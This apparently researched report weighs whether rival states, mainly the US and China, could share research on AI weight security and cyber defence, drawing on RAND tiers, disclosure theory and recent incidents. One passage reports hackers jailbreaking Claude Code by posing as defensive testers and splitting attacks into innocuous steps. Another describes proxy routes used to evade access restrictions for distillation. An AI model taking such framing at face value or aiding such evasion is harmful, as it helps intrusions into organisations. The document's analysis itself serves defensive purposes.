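# Why model weight security and AI cyber defence research are held back from rival states

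## What is being protected, and from whom?

Model weight security is the practice of stopping thieves from copying trained AI models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's involvement. The field covers where to store the weights, which employees may use them, and how to detect a theft in progress. AI cyber defence is a related field that uses AI models to find and repair software flaws and to detect intruders in computer networks.

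Defenders usually gain by pooling what they know. A bank that learns of a new attack, for example, warns other banks. Sharing is harder with a rival state, meaning a government that competes for strategic advantage in AI and has the means to steal from its competitor. The United States and China are the main case. Both have leading AI developers and large hacking operations, and each publicly accuses the other of breaking into its computers. If an American laboratory explains its defences to Chinese colleagues, the intelligence service it most wants to keep out may learn about them too, whatever those colleagues intend, and Chinese laboratories have the same worry about Americans.

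### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It covers frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The weights of such a model are the product of expensive computing power, training data and a long series of engineering improvements. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. On the same 2024 estimates, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate. Someone who already had GPT-4's weights could therefore generate more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of training it. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying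 to steal frontier AI models*, RAND's lead author added that the direct training costs leave out talent and infrastructure, so a thief would save even more.

Besides saving money, stealing a model's weights lets the thief avoid the developer's controls. Paying customers use the model through the developer's service, where the developer can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. A thief with a copy of the weights avoids these controls, and nobody can recall the copy. According to RAND, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which an expert might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model.

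The size of model weights helps the defender. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read the whole file, so a developer can keep the weights on a few machines and let staff use them through software that never hands over a copy. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the RAND work to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. These can't be confined in the same way because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. The experts at their workshop pointed out that the core of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

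Whether weights or insights are worth more depends on the thief. A weight file gives immediate use of one model, while an insight can improve every model the thief later trains, if the thief has the computing power and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a state with many engineers but few advanced chips might well prefer the insight. Weights are also easier to protect than insights, and a developer that secured its weights perfectly could still lose much of its lead through insights shared in conversation.

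### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time and money behind them. It pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop attacks of that class. The budgets below are for a single operation.

| Class and level | Resources behind the attack | Typical attacker | Example of a defence at that level |
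|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | A second login step besides the password |
| OC2, SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A criminal syndicate, a well-funded terrorist group, a disgruntled employee | Staff access only through software that resists copying |
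| OC4, SL4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure | A state-sponsored hacking group or foreign intelligence agency | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
| OC5, SL5 | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Data centres with one-way data links |

The levels are cumulative. In the SL4 example, the large size of the weights helps the defender. If hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte file out of the building takes 23 days, and an intruder cannot raise the limit through software. For SL5, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a purpose-built facility whose designers divide the system into strictly separate parts and prove mathematically that the protocols between them behave as intended.

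The step from OC3 to OC4 matters most for cooperation between rivals, because it roughly separates non-state thieves (criminals, terrorists, insiders, companies) from states. It is also where the framework is least well supported. The feasibility scores behind the levels are rough averages of expert opinion, and RAND found much more agreement about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. RAND also defines the highest security level more tentatively, writing that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year.

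### Six layers of security knowledge

"Security research" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a developer might happily publish one and guard another with its life. From the most general to the most specific:

- General principles, such as keeping independent layers of defence and giving each employee the least access the job requires.
- Published standards. At SL3, for instance, RAND asks for the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US government document on protecting sensitive information that anyone may read.
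- A developer's own design: which machines hold the weights, what software stands between them and the staff, how many people must approve an unusual request.
- Monitoring rules, meaning what the developer records and what sets off an alarm.
- Known gaps, the weaknesses a defender knows or suspects and has not yet closed. RAND expects a developer at SL3 to keep a written register of its risks, which a thief would find very useful.
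- Knowledge of attacks: who is attempting what, with which tools, and what traces they leave. Defenders call this threat intelligence when they pass it to each other.

The first two layers are already public, and RAND published its benchmarks for all five levels on the open web. On the rest, it accepts that companies hold information they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally", but warns that planning security entirely in private leaves the public dependent on one team's view of the threat. Attack knowledge is the hardest layer to place. For a small number of advanced methods, RAND found no public evidence and relied on several experts' word that states had used them.

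### Evidence that states are the main threat

States are the main threat in the sense that they are the hardest attackers to stop. Most attempts on a company's network come from people with far fewer resources, and even amateurs can use several routes into an AI developer, such as exposed passwords and careless configuration. But of the 38 attack routes that RAND lists, eight are likely out of reach for attackers below its OC4 capability level and feasible for states. RAND also cites figures that indicate the scale of state resources. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Leaked documents showed that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and the Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank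 the two countries, but they show that both governments have resources well beyond those of any criminal group.

American agencies have repeatedly warned about Chinese state hacking. In August 2025 CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, urged operators of critical infrastructure to look for signs that Chinese state-sponsored groups were already inside their networks. In 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, described covert networks that China-linked groups build from hijacked devices.

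In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its frontier model, Claude, through the programming tool Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and broke the work into steps that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and said that the group got into a small number of the targets. The hackers used Claude as customers, so Anthropic could see the activity, close the accounts and warn the victims. It could not have seen what they did with a stolen copy.

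China makes similar accusations against the United States. In 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defence research. In April 2025 police in Harbin offered a reward for three people they named as NSA operatives and accused of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had spent years hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, starting with its staff's phones. Neither government has accepted the other's claims. Some independent evidence supports the Chinese view of American conduct. Documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported in 2014, described an NSA operation inside the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.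 Chinese AI developers have reason to plan for similar operations against them.

### The distillation advisory of September 2026

The most detailed American accusation about AI models came on 8 September 2026, in a joint cybersecurity advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies call it a legitimate technique in general but accuse six Chinese companies of abusing it: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They allege that these companies have drawn billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation has become the core of how they develop models. The agencies attribute the campaigns to the companies and say they happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government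 directed them.

American developers restrict access from China, so most of the alleged methods are ways to get around those restrictions. The companies allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, through resellers that strip out information about the user, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Teams of developers allegedly shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When an American developer blocked one route, software switched the traffic to another. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the companies also checked the quality of the answers to detect whether an American developer was deliberately giving them worse ones.

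The agencies nevertheless recommend this countermeasure, subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers. They also advise developers to watch for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription, and for new accounts that go straight to maximum use. They gave this advice in a document marked for unrestricted distribution, which the six companies could read on the day it came out. Each developer's own thresholds and methods for degrading answers stay private. The agencies call for further information-sharing "spanning the U.S. Government, private industry, and allied nations", which leaves China out.

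Distillation and weight theft are different acts, though press reports conflate them. According to the NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, users of a closed model ordinarily send inputs and receive outputs but cannot reach the weights. A distiller has only this access and uses it to train a different model, which learns some of the first one's abilities. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memorandum on Chinese distillation. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported this as foreign entities "cracking into" American networks to extract models. But the article also relays Kratsios's point that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, whereas a thief with the weights would have all of them. The two acts require different defences, because a distiller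 with a valid account has no need to enter an air-gapped vault, and an intruder in the data centre bypasses account checks.

American officials nevertheless treat distillation as a security matter. Kratsios argued that distillers can strip the safeguards from the resulting models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, reports that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system built on DeepSeek's model. CNAS also predicts that more capable Chinese models will help hacking groups such as Volt Typhoon, which it says has already infiltrated critical US systems.

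Some of the advisory's dates do not fit together. NSA, CISA and FBI state that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released on 29 September 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, an entry in a database of AI models. VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek's V3 family first appeared in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions under the same name, since DeepSeek kept updating V3 through 2025. But DeepSeek's change log dates V3.2-Exp to the day Sonnet 4.5 was released, so the first listed update that could plausibly have drawn on Sonnet 4.5 is V3.2, dated 1 December, well after the stated period. The advisory also includes GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, which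 is odd because OpenAI released it as an open-weight model that anyone may download.

These errors weaken the passage on DeepSeek more than the general charge, which has other support. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each reported distillation attacks, and Lawfare reports Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts. All of this evidence comes from the companies that say they were wronged or from their government. Writing in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence. That objection is overstated, since the agencies' document names models, periods and methods, but its passages on the individual companies contain no account records or traffic data that an outsider could check.

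### China's answer

The Chinese government rejected the advisory the next day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Mao called the allegations false, credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and said the two countries should cooperate more on AI. China's Ministry of Commerce argued at greater length in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. It said American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It called the geographic restrictions in American user agreements unfair terms imposed by companies that abuse a dominant position, and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect those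 companies' commercial interests. The ministry threatened countermeasures against any action to contain Chinese AI companies, but also offered talks through the intergovernmental AI dialogue that both presidents had agreed to.

China's Ministry of Commerce had made an earlier version of the case in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said Washington had ignored the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, from which the agencies say Moonshot took significant data, and Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. Five weeks is too little time to build a frontier model from scratch using another model's answers, but it could be enough to refine one that is nearly finished, so the dates do not settle the dispute.

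Much of the dispute is about which rules count, and neither side's account involves stolen weights. Training on an open-weight model whose licence permits it breaks no one's terms, but buying access through proxies to a service closed to Chinese users does, if the American account is right. The ministry replies that those terms have no legitimacy. Whether someone sees protectionism in the advisory or a campaign of theft depends on whether they accept that reply.

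### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

None of these American accusations includes a confirmed theft of frontier model weights by a state. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and both leaked through people with legitimate early access. The best-known American criminal case over AI secrets, against a former Google engineer, concerned chip and data-centre designs.

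The lack of public reports of states stealing frontier model weights offers little reassurance. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most advanced intrusions also run for years before anyone finds them. A state that had copied a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might too. Security teams therefore have to plan for state attackers by inferring their abilities from serious breaches at intelligence agencies, nuclear facilities, and large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft.

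## What would a rival learn from shared security research?

Before thieves can steal a model's weights, they have to find out where the developer keeps them and what protects them. Security specialists call this reconnaissance. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) describes it as critical because it significantly raises the chance of a successful breach. A rival that joined a shared research project could do some of this reconnaissance through the project. It might learn the developer's attack surface (all the points where an attacker could try to enter a system or take data from it), monitoring practices, and unfixed weaknesses.

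### The attack surface

Anyone can download RAND's list of 38 attack routes, which range from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The list is generic, so a thief still has to work out which routes exist at a particular company, such as whether there is a second, less secure copy of the weights and which suppliers can reach the internal network. Finding this out by probing takes skilled staff and time, and every probe may leave a trace.

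Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, offer a way to quantify that risk. They model an attacker who is already inside a network and moves step by step towards a target while a defender checks the network at random times. If the attacker averages two moves per check, each move has a two-thirds chance of coming before the next check. A two-step route therefore succeeds 44 percent of the time (two-thirds squared) and a five-step route 13 percent (two-thirds to the fifth power). At that rate, a thief whose map saves three wasted steps is more than three times as likely to reach the target before a check.

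The experimental evidence is more mixed. *Perry* (2025) presents a framework for testing deception in computer networks. When an attacker knew part of a network's layout, planting false information slowed the attacker by 54.5 percent on average, which suggests that attackers rely on a map when they have one. But most attackers in the tests were quick enough to explore every path, even in networks with fixed decoys. A good map would have saved them time, but it would not have determined whether the attack worked.

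### Monitoring practices

Knowing a developer's monitoring rules mainly lowers a thief's risk of detection. If a developer investigates every outgoing transfer above a certain size, a thief who knows the limit can stay below it, while one who doesn't has to send data out very slowly or risk being caught.

Some defences work even if a rival knows how they are built. A hardware cap on outgoing data would slow the copying of weights just as much if the thief had read the specification. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything except the key is public. Disclosure would weaken an alarm system, because an intruder who knew the threshold could stay below it, and would weaken decoys even more. *Perry* reports that defenders could find and remove many intruders when their decoys reacted to events in the network, but an intruder with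 a list of the decoys would avoid them.

Kouam and Rass use a small example to show the value of hiding a sensor. A network has two short routes to the target and one long one. An attacker succeeds 80 percent of the time on an unguarded short route and 35 percent of the time on the long one. The defender can guard only one of four points. An attacker who knows which point is guarded takes a short route that avoids it and succeeds 80 percent of the time. An attacker who thinks all four points are equally likely to be guarded expects to succeed on a short route only 60 percent of the time, because there is a one-in-four chance that the sensor is on that route.

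How much secrecy helps depends on the shape of the network. When Kouam and Rass ran their model on a mobile industrial robot, where most routes pass through a few bottlenecks, the attacker's knowledge changed neither the best defence nor the results. It did matter on a larger test network with four largely independent lines of attack. A frontier developer with many employees, suppliers and data centres is probably more like the larger network, although one that forces all access to the weights through a single guarded point is closer to the robot. The model also assumes that sensors never miss an intruder, so it probably overstates the value of knowing where they are.

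### Defensive gaps

A list of unfixed weaknesses helps a thief most, because the thief no longer has to search for a way in. In 2025 state-linked hackers broke into F5, an American company whose BIG-IP products manage and protect network traffic. They stole information about unfixed vulnerabilities and part of the BIG-IP source code. *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), a notice from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, quotes CISA's warning that the code could give the hackers a "technical advantage", including in the search for zero-days, flaws that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that the theft had been attributed to a China-based espionage group, while F5 referred only to a nation-state.

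F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August, according to CyberScoop, and in September the Justice Department let it delay telling the public. The company disclosed the theft on 15 October and issued updates for the high-severity flaws described in the stolen files. FedRAMP asked cloud providers to act within a week. At the end of that week, F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) reported 24,000 downloads of the new versions and no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. This is F5's own account, and customers who had not yet updated were still exposed. But no one has reported an attack that used the flaws before the updates were issued.

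### Ten routes to the weights

An invented example shows why that order matters. Suppose ten routes lead to a model's weights. Nine of them work 5 percent of the time, and the tenth, which has an unfixed gap, works 40 percent of the time. A thief who picks a route at random succeeds 8.5 percent of the time, the average of the ten, while one who knows about the gap and uses it succeeds 40 percent of the time, nearly five times as often.

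Now suppose that sharing the problem with outside researchers gets the gap closed. All ten routes then work 5 percent of the time, so even a thief who knows everything succeeds only 5 percent of the time, compared with 8.5 percent when the developer kept the gap secret. Disclosure can therefore make the developer much less safe or somewhat safer, depending on whether the repair comes before the attack.

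Sharing makes the developer safer only if the developer repairs the gap before the thief uses it more than nine times out of ten. If the repair comes first with probability r, the informed thief's chance of success is 5r + 40(1 − r) percent, which falls below 8.5 percent only when r is more than 0.9.

This assumes that nobody would have closed the gap otherwise. Often a developer could get the same help from its own contractors or from researchers in allied countries, in which case telling the rival adds risk and fixes nothing more. The case for including the rival is strongest where its researchers know something the others don't, or where both sides depend on the same flawed product.

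Some weaknesses take so long to repair that attackers who learned of them could exploit them first. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each of them, during tests of unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet services rely on. These flaws are mathematical, so a software patch can't remove them, and organisations have to move to newer standards based on different principles. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, though they originally expected this to take several years. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods. Even these two companies need months to move, so publishing the details would have given attackers a long time to exploit the weaknesses.

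### Four risks of cooperation

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks to weigh in joint research between rivals. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, or give a hostile participant an opening to do harm. The paper rates four areas of research on each risk: verification (checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used), protocols (written codes of practice), infrastructure (shared tools and computers) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do).

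| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

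These ratings are expert judgements, and the table has no row for security research. Applying the same reasoning, weight security should do well on the first two risks, since better locks don't make a model more capable. (AI cyber defence does worse, because a model that finds flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker.)

Sharing either kind of research carries a high risk of exposing sensitive information. The risk is low for protocols because they mostly record what all the parties already know. A developer's alarm settings and unfixed security gaps, however, are valuable because others don't know them. Bucknall and colleagues write that the specific measures individual developers use to protect weights "must remain confidential", though they suggest that countries could develop common standards for weight security.

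Their main example of this risk comes from cyber defence. Suppose researchers from two rival states want to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to each country's digital infrastructure. A useful estimate may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. For a power grid, this could mean which control systems the operators use, how those systems connect and which ones lack updates. The risk model would then contain much of what an attacker needs, and better research would be more useful to a hostile reader. Using an imaginary grid would avoid this problem, but neither government would learn much about its own grid.

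Security research also gives a hostile participant unusually good opportunities to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could hide a backdoor, a secret way in, in a jointly built system, or misuse shared resources. A backdoor would be more dangerous in monitoring software than in a document translation tool, because monitoring software often needs wide access to the network it watches. The backdoor could let a thief in and also hide the theft. For joint verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the code in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This could also work for security software, as long as each developer kept its own settings private.

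### Indirect leakage

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, examined what American and Chinese participants could safely discuss in unofficial dialogues about AI. They considered the danger that participants would spread knowledge of how to build AI that could be put to military or harmful use, and the danger that they would reveal how capable their own country's models were. Listeners can infer capabilities from ordinary remarks. If some participants keep returning to AI-enabled cyberattacks, for instance, others may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that those participants have seen a model get better at such attacks. A developer that suddenly tightens its precautions may seem to have built a more dangerous model. Anthropic's safety policy at the time called for stronger protection of weights once its models reached a higher risk level, a change that outsiders would have struggled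 to observe. An employee who mentioned the new controls at a dialogue would have hinted that a model had reached that level.

Discussing security can also reveal weaknesses. An engineer who asks how other companies detect slow copying between two internal networks may reveal that their own employer can't. Avoiding a subject can be just as informative. If a delegation talks freely about passwords, suppliers and locked doors but goes quiet when someone mentions disgruntled staff, a listener learns to look for weaknesses there. The delegation could decline all questions about current defences, which would hide the weak spot but leave much less to talk about.

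Attendance lists are useful to spies too. Someone who can discuss weight storage in detail probably has access to it or works with people who do. RAND's list of attack routes includes bribery, extortion and the placement of job candidates, all of which are easier for an attacker who knows who does what. Guest and Williams did not analyse espionage against participants and invited others to study it, so it is hard to say how much dialogues add to what a spy could learn from professional networking sites.

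Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors sent to verify a data centre's computing power could also see its security systems and gather details of the hardware and its vulnerabilities. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, as a case where the parties agreed in advance to limit what observers could learn. The aircraft carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft before it takes off. A data-centre equivalent might be a device that reports only the number of chips.

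A rival can learn something even from a guarded announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the methods and exact dates of their cryptographic discoveries. The dates might have helped a rival work out how capable a model has to be to find such weaknesses. But calling for a faster switch to the new standards necessarily revealed that the weaknesses exist and that the new standards don't share them, which narrows the search for anyone else looking for them.

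### Does a capable state know most of this already?

One objection to secrecy is that the best intelligence services can find all this out for themselves, so it might do little except keep honest researchers apart. Considerable evidence supports this. RAND notes that analysts often judge an attack by what it would cost to develop from scratch, for example $500,000 for a way to take over a Chrome browser, but a state that already has the tools can reuse them for much less. RAND also assumes that capable states have methods that defenders have never seen, because some states have used new techniques years or decades before anyone else discovered them. In a letter to F5, the US senator Bill Cassidy cites a Bloomberg report that the hackers had been in the company's systems since 2023, and an intruder would learn more from two years of such access than from any conference.

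Inside knowledge is also less valuable to a patient attacker. In the ten-route example, a thief who can try every route once without being caught succeeds 62 percent of the time, and knowing about the gap beforehand changes only where the thief starts. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), a study of deception as a defence, similarly concludes that modest expense or doubt can put off an opportunistic attacker, but an attacker who places an almost unlimited value on the target will keep going. Deception then gives the defender only delay and information about the attacker.

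Delay is still useful, since each extra attempt gives the defender another chance to notice the thief or fix the weakness. The F5 hackers were highly skilled but still took files about the company's flaws, which suggests that the files contained something they didn't already know. General skill at breaking into networks doesn't include knowing which flaws a particular company has yet to fix. What a spy learned two years ago may also be out of date, while a continuing research partnership would keep that knowledge current. Through the partnership, the details could also reach companies and weaker hacking groups that could never have spent two years inside F5.

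The objection is therefore much stronger for general methods, which a capable state almost certainly knows, than for current alarm settings and open gaps. Where it holds, it favours sharing. If the thief already knows about the gap in the ten-route example, keeping quiet leaves the chance of theft at 40 percent, so sharing helps if it brings any chance of a repair. If there is an even chance that the thief knows, the developer needs to win the race to repair only 45 percent of the time, instead of 90. But developers seldom know what a foreign intelligence service has found. F5 apparently took about two years to learn that it had an intruder.

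## Can an AI developer's defences be public and still work?

Developers seldom know how much a foreign intelligence service has found out, so the safest defences are those that would still work if it knew everything. Cryptographers have designed ciphers on that assumption since the nineteenth century.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the enemy must be able to capture the system without causing trouble. He used "system" to mean the tables, code books and machines that turn a message into cipher. It did not include the key, a short piece of information that sets how the system scrambles a message. *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a textbook, quotes the American mathematician Claude Shannon's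 later, shorter version, "The enemy knows the system".

Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. Many officers need the code book, and even a loyal officer might lose his copy in battle. An army can't quickly replace all its code books. He therefore wanted a key that people could remember without notes and change whenever they liked.

Modern keys are even better secrets. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 random ones and zeros, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and studying the cipher's design doesn't help anyone guess which one is in use. The key is small enough to store in a tamper-resistant chip, and its owner can replace it in minutes. Replacing the cipher itself could take years. (The principle applies to sound designs. A newly found flaw in a cipher is a different matter, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld theirs.)

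Among an AI developer's defences, the layout of a data centre resembles the code book. Builders, suppliers and hundreds of staff may know it, and the developer can't change it if one of them reveals it. An alarm threshold is more like the key, since few people need to know it and the developer can change it in an afternoon. It is a weak key, though, because there may be only a few dozen sensible values and a thief can guess.

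Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy has the system, which is different from telling them to publish it. He also thought that any good system must allow changes of key, but that an army would be wrong to count on making them during a long campaign.

### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

Military planners tend to assume the opposite, that "loose lips sink ships". In 2004 Peter Swire, an American law professor and former White House privacy adviser, published a model of when each view is right. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, its two variables are how much disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them how to fix the weakness or alerting more of them to it. High and low values of each give four cases, which the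 table illustrates with examples from weight security.

| Swire's case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example from weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | The code of a widely used encryption program |
| Military | High | Low | One developer's alarm thresholds |
| Information sharing | High | High | The traces of an attack now under way against several developers |
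| Public domain | Low | Low | Advice to use a second login step |

When defenders share information, they want to keep it from attackers. A rival state complicates this because it may be both a defender and an attacker.

Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when many outsiders use the same product, when nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them all to install a fix. These conditions all hold for a popular operating system, but much less so for a frontier developer's weight storage. Only a few companies have anything similar, their security chiefs can talk in private, and each company can order its own staff to fix a problem.

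An earlier draft by Swire, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explained why hidden defences become less effective. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but later ones learn to walk around it. A high wall keeps working even though everyone can see it. How quickly a hidden defence loses value depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time and whether they share what they learn. Hidden cameras stay useful longer than pits because an intruder can come and go without noticing them.

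Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that defenders can't easily estimate how much attackers learn, and that those who underestimate it make bad decisions. Swire agreed that this was often hard to estimate, but thought surveillance was one clear case where secrecy helps.

Software makers get little benefit from surprise because an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary, as Aitel (2004) pointed out in *Re: Security & Obscurity*. Swire replied that this isn't always possible when the program runs on someone else's system. AI developers face both situations. A state can buy the same commercial firewall or chip that a developer uses and practise on it for years, but it can't buy a copy of the developer's own monitoring system, and each practice run on the real one risks setting off an alarm.

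### Can open and closed systems be equally secure?

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that in an ideal world publishing a system's design helps attackers and defenders equally. His proof concerns large programs with many bugs. Testers find the easiest bugs first, so later bugs take longer to find. After t hours of testing and repair, further testing finds security failures at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing therefore makes the program about ten times as hard to break.

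Suppose the maker withholds the source code, and this makes every bug λ times harder to find. Attackers slow down by a factor of λ. But the testers don't have the code either, so in t hours they find only as many bugs as they would have found in t/λ hours with it, and the two effects cancel out.

Anderson cites estimates of λ between three and five for mature software. If λ is 4, K is 1 and testers with the code have worked for 10,000 hours, an attacker with the code needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If the testers don't have the code, their 10,000 hours are equivalent to only 2,500 hours with it. An attacker with the code would then need about 2,500 hours, but an attacker without it takes four times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

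The proof assumes that bugs are independent, that people find them at random and that the maker fixes them immediately. It also assumes that most testers know as little about the product as the attackers do. This last assumption is reasonable for a large commercial product, because the tens of thousands of outsiders who try it soon do more testing than the maker's own staff.

An AI developer's own engineers do nearly all the testing of its weight storage, and they have full access, so secrecy slows the attacker without slowing them. In an adaptation of Anderson's formula, the attacker finds flaws at a rate of K/(λt). If the developer published everything and friendly outsiders added u hours of testing, the rate would be K/(t + u). Publication therefore makes the system safer only if u is greater than (λ − 1)t. If λ is 4, the outsiders would have to do more than three times as much testing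 as the staff.

Volunteers might well do that much for an encryption program that millions of people use. But if one company published its data centre's defences, the most diligent reader would probably be a foreign intelligence service. Anderson considered a similar worry that volunteers would probably give the duller parts of open-source software less attention than an enemy government might.

He also showed why a large number of rare bugs favours the attacker. Suppose a system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one of them after about a thousand hours. A defender who has searched for a million hours has only about a one in a thousand chance of having found that bug.

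*The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* argues that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but that people debating whether to publish AI research can't assume publishing it will do the same.

### Publishing the odds but not the draw

Kerckhoffs's principle can also apply to a guard's patrol. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two rooms each night. One room holds a developer's newest model, worth 3 to a thief, and the other holds an older model worth 1. If the guard always watches the newest model, the thief takes the older one and gains 1.

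Suppose instead that the guard chooses at random each evening, with a three-in-four chance of watching the newest model. A thief who goes for the newest model gets it one time in four, for an average gain of 0.75. A thief who goes for the older one gets it three times in four, also for an average gain of 0.75. The developer could publish these odds without helping the thief, because both choices have the same average gain.

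Each night's draw has to stay secret. A thief who knows where the guard is can always go to the other room, taking the older model three-quarters of the time and the newest model a quarter of the time. This doubles the thief's average gain to 1.5. The draw works like a cipher key because it is small, random and new each night.

Swire similarly suggested that the defender in his pit example keep filling in old pits and digging new ones unpredictably, so that even a perfect map from the last attack is useless. This only works for defences that are easy to change. A developer can change its patrol routes every night, but not the design of its data centre.

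### Data caps, alarms and decoys

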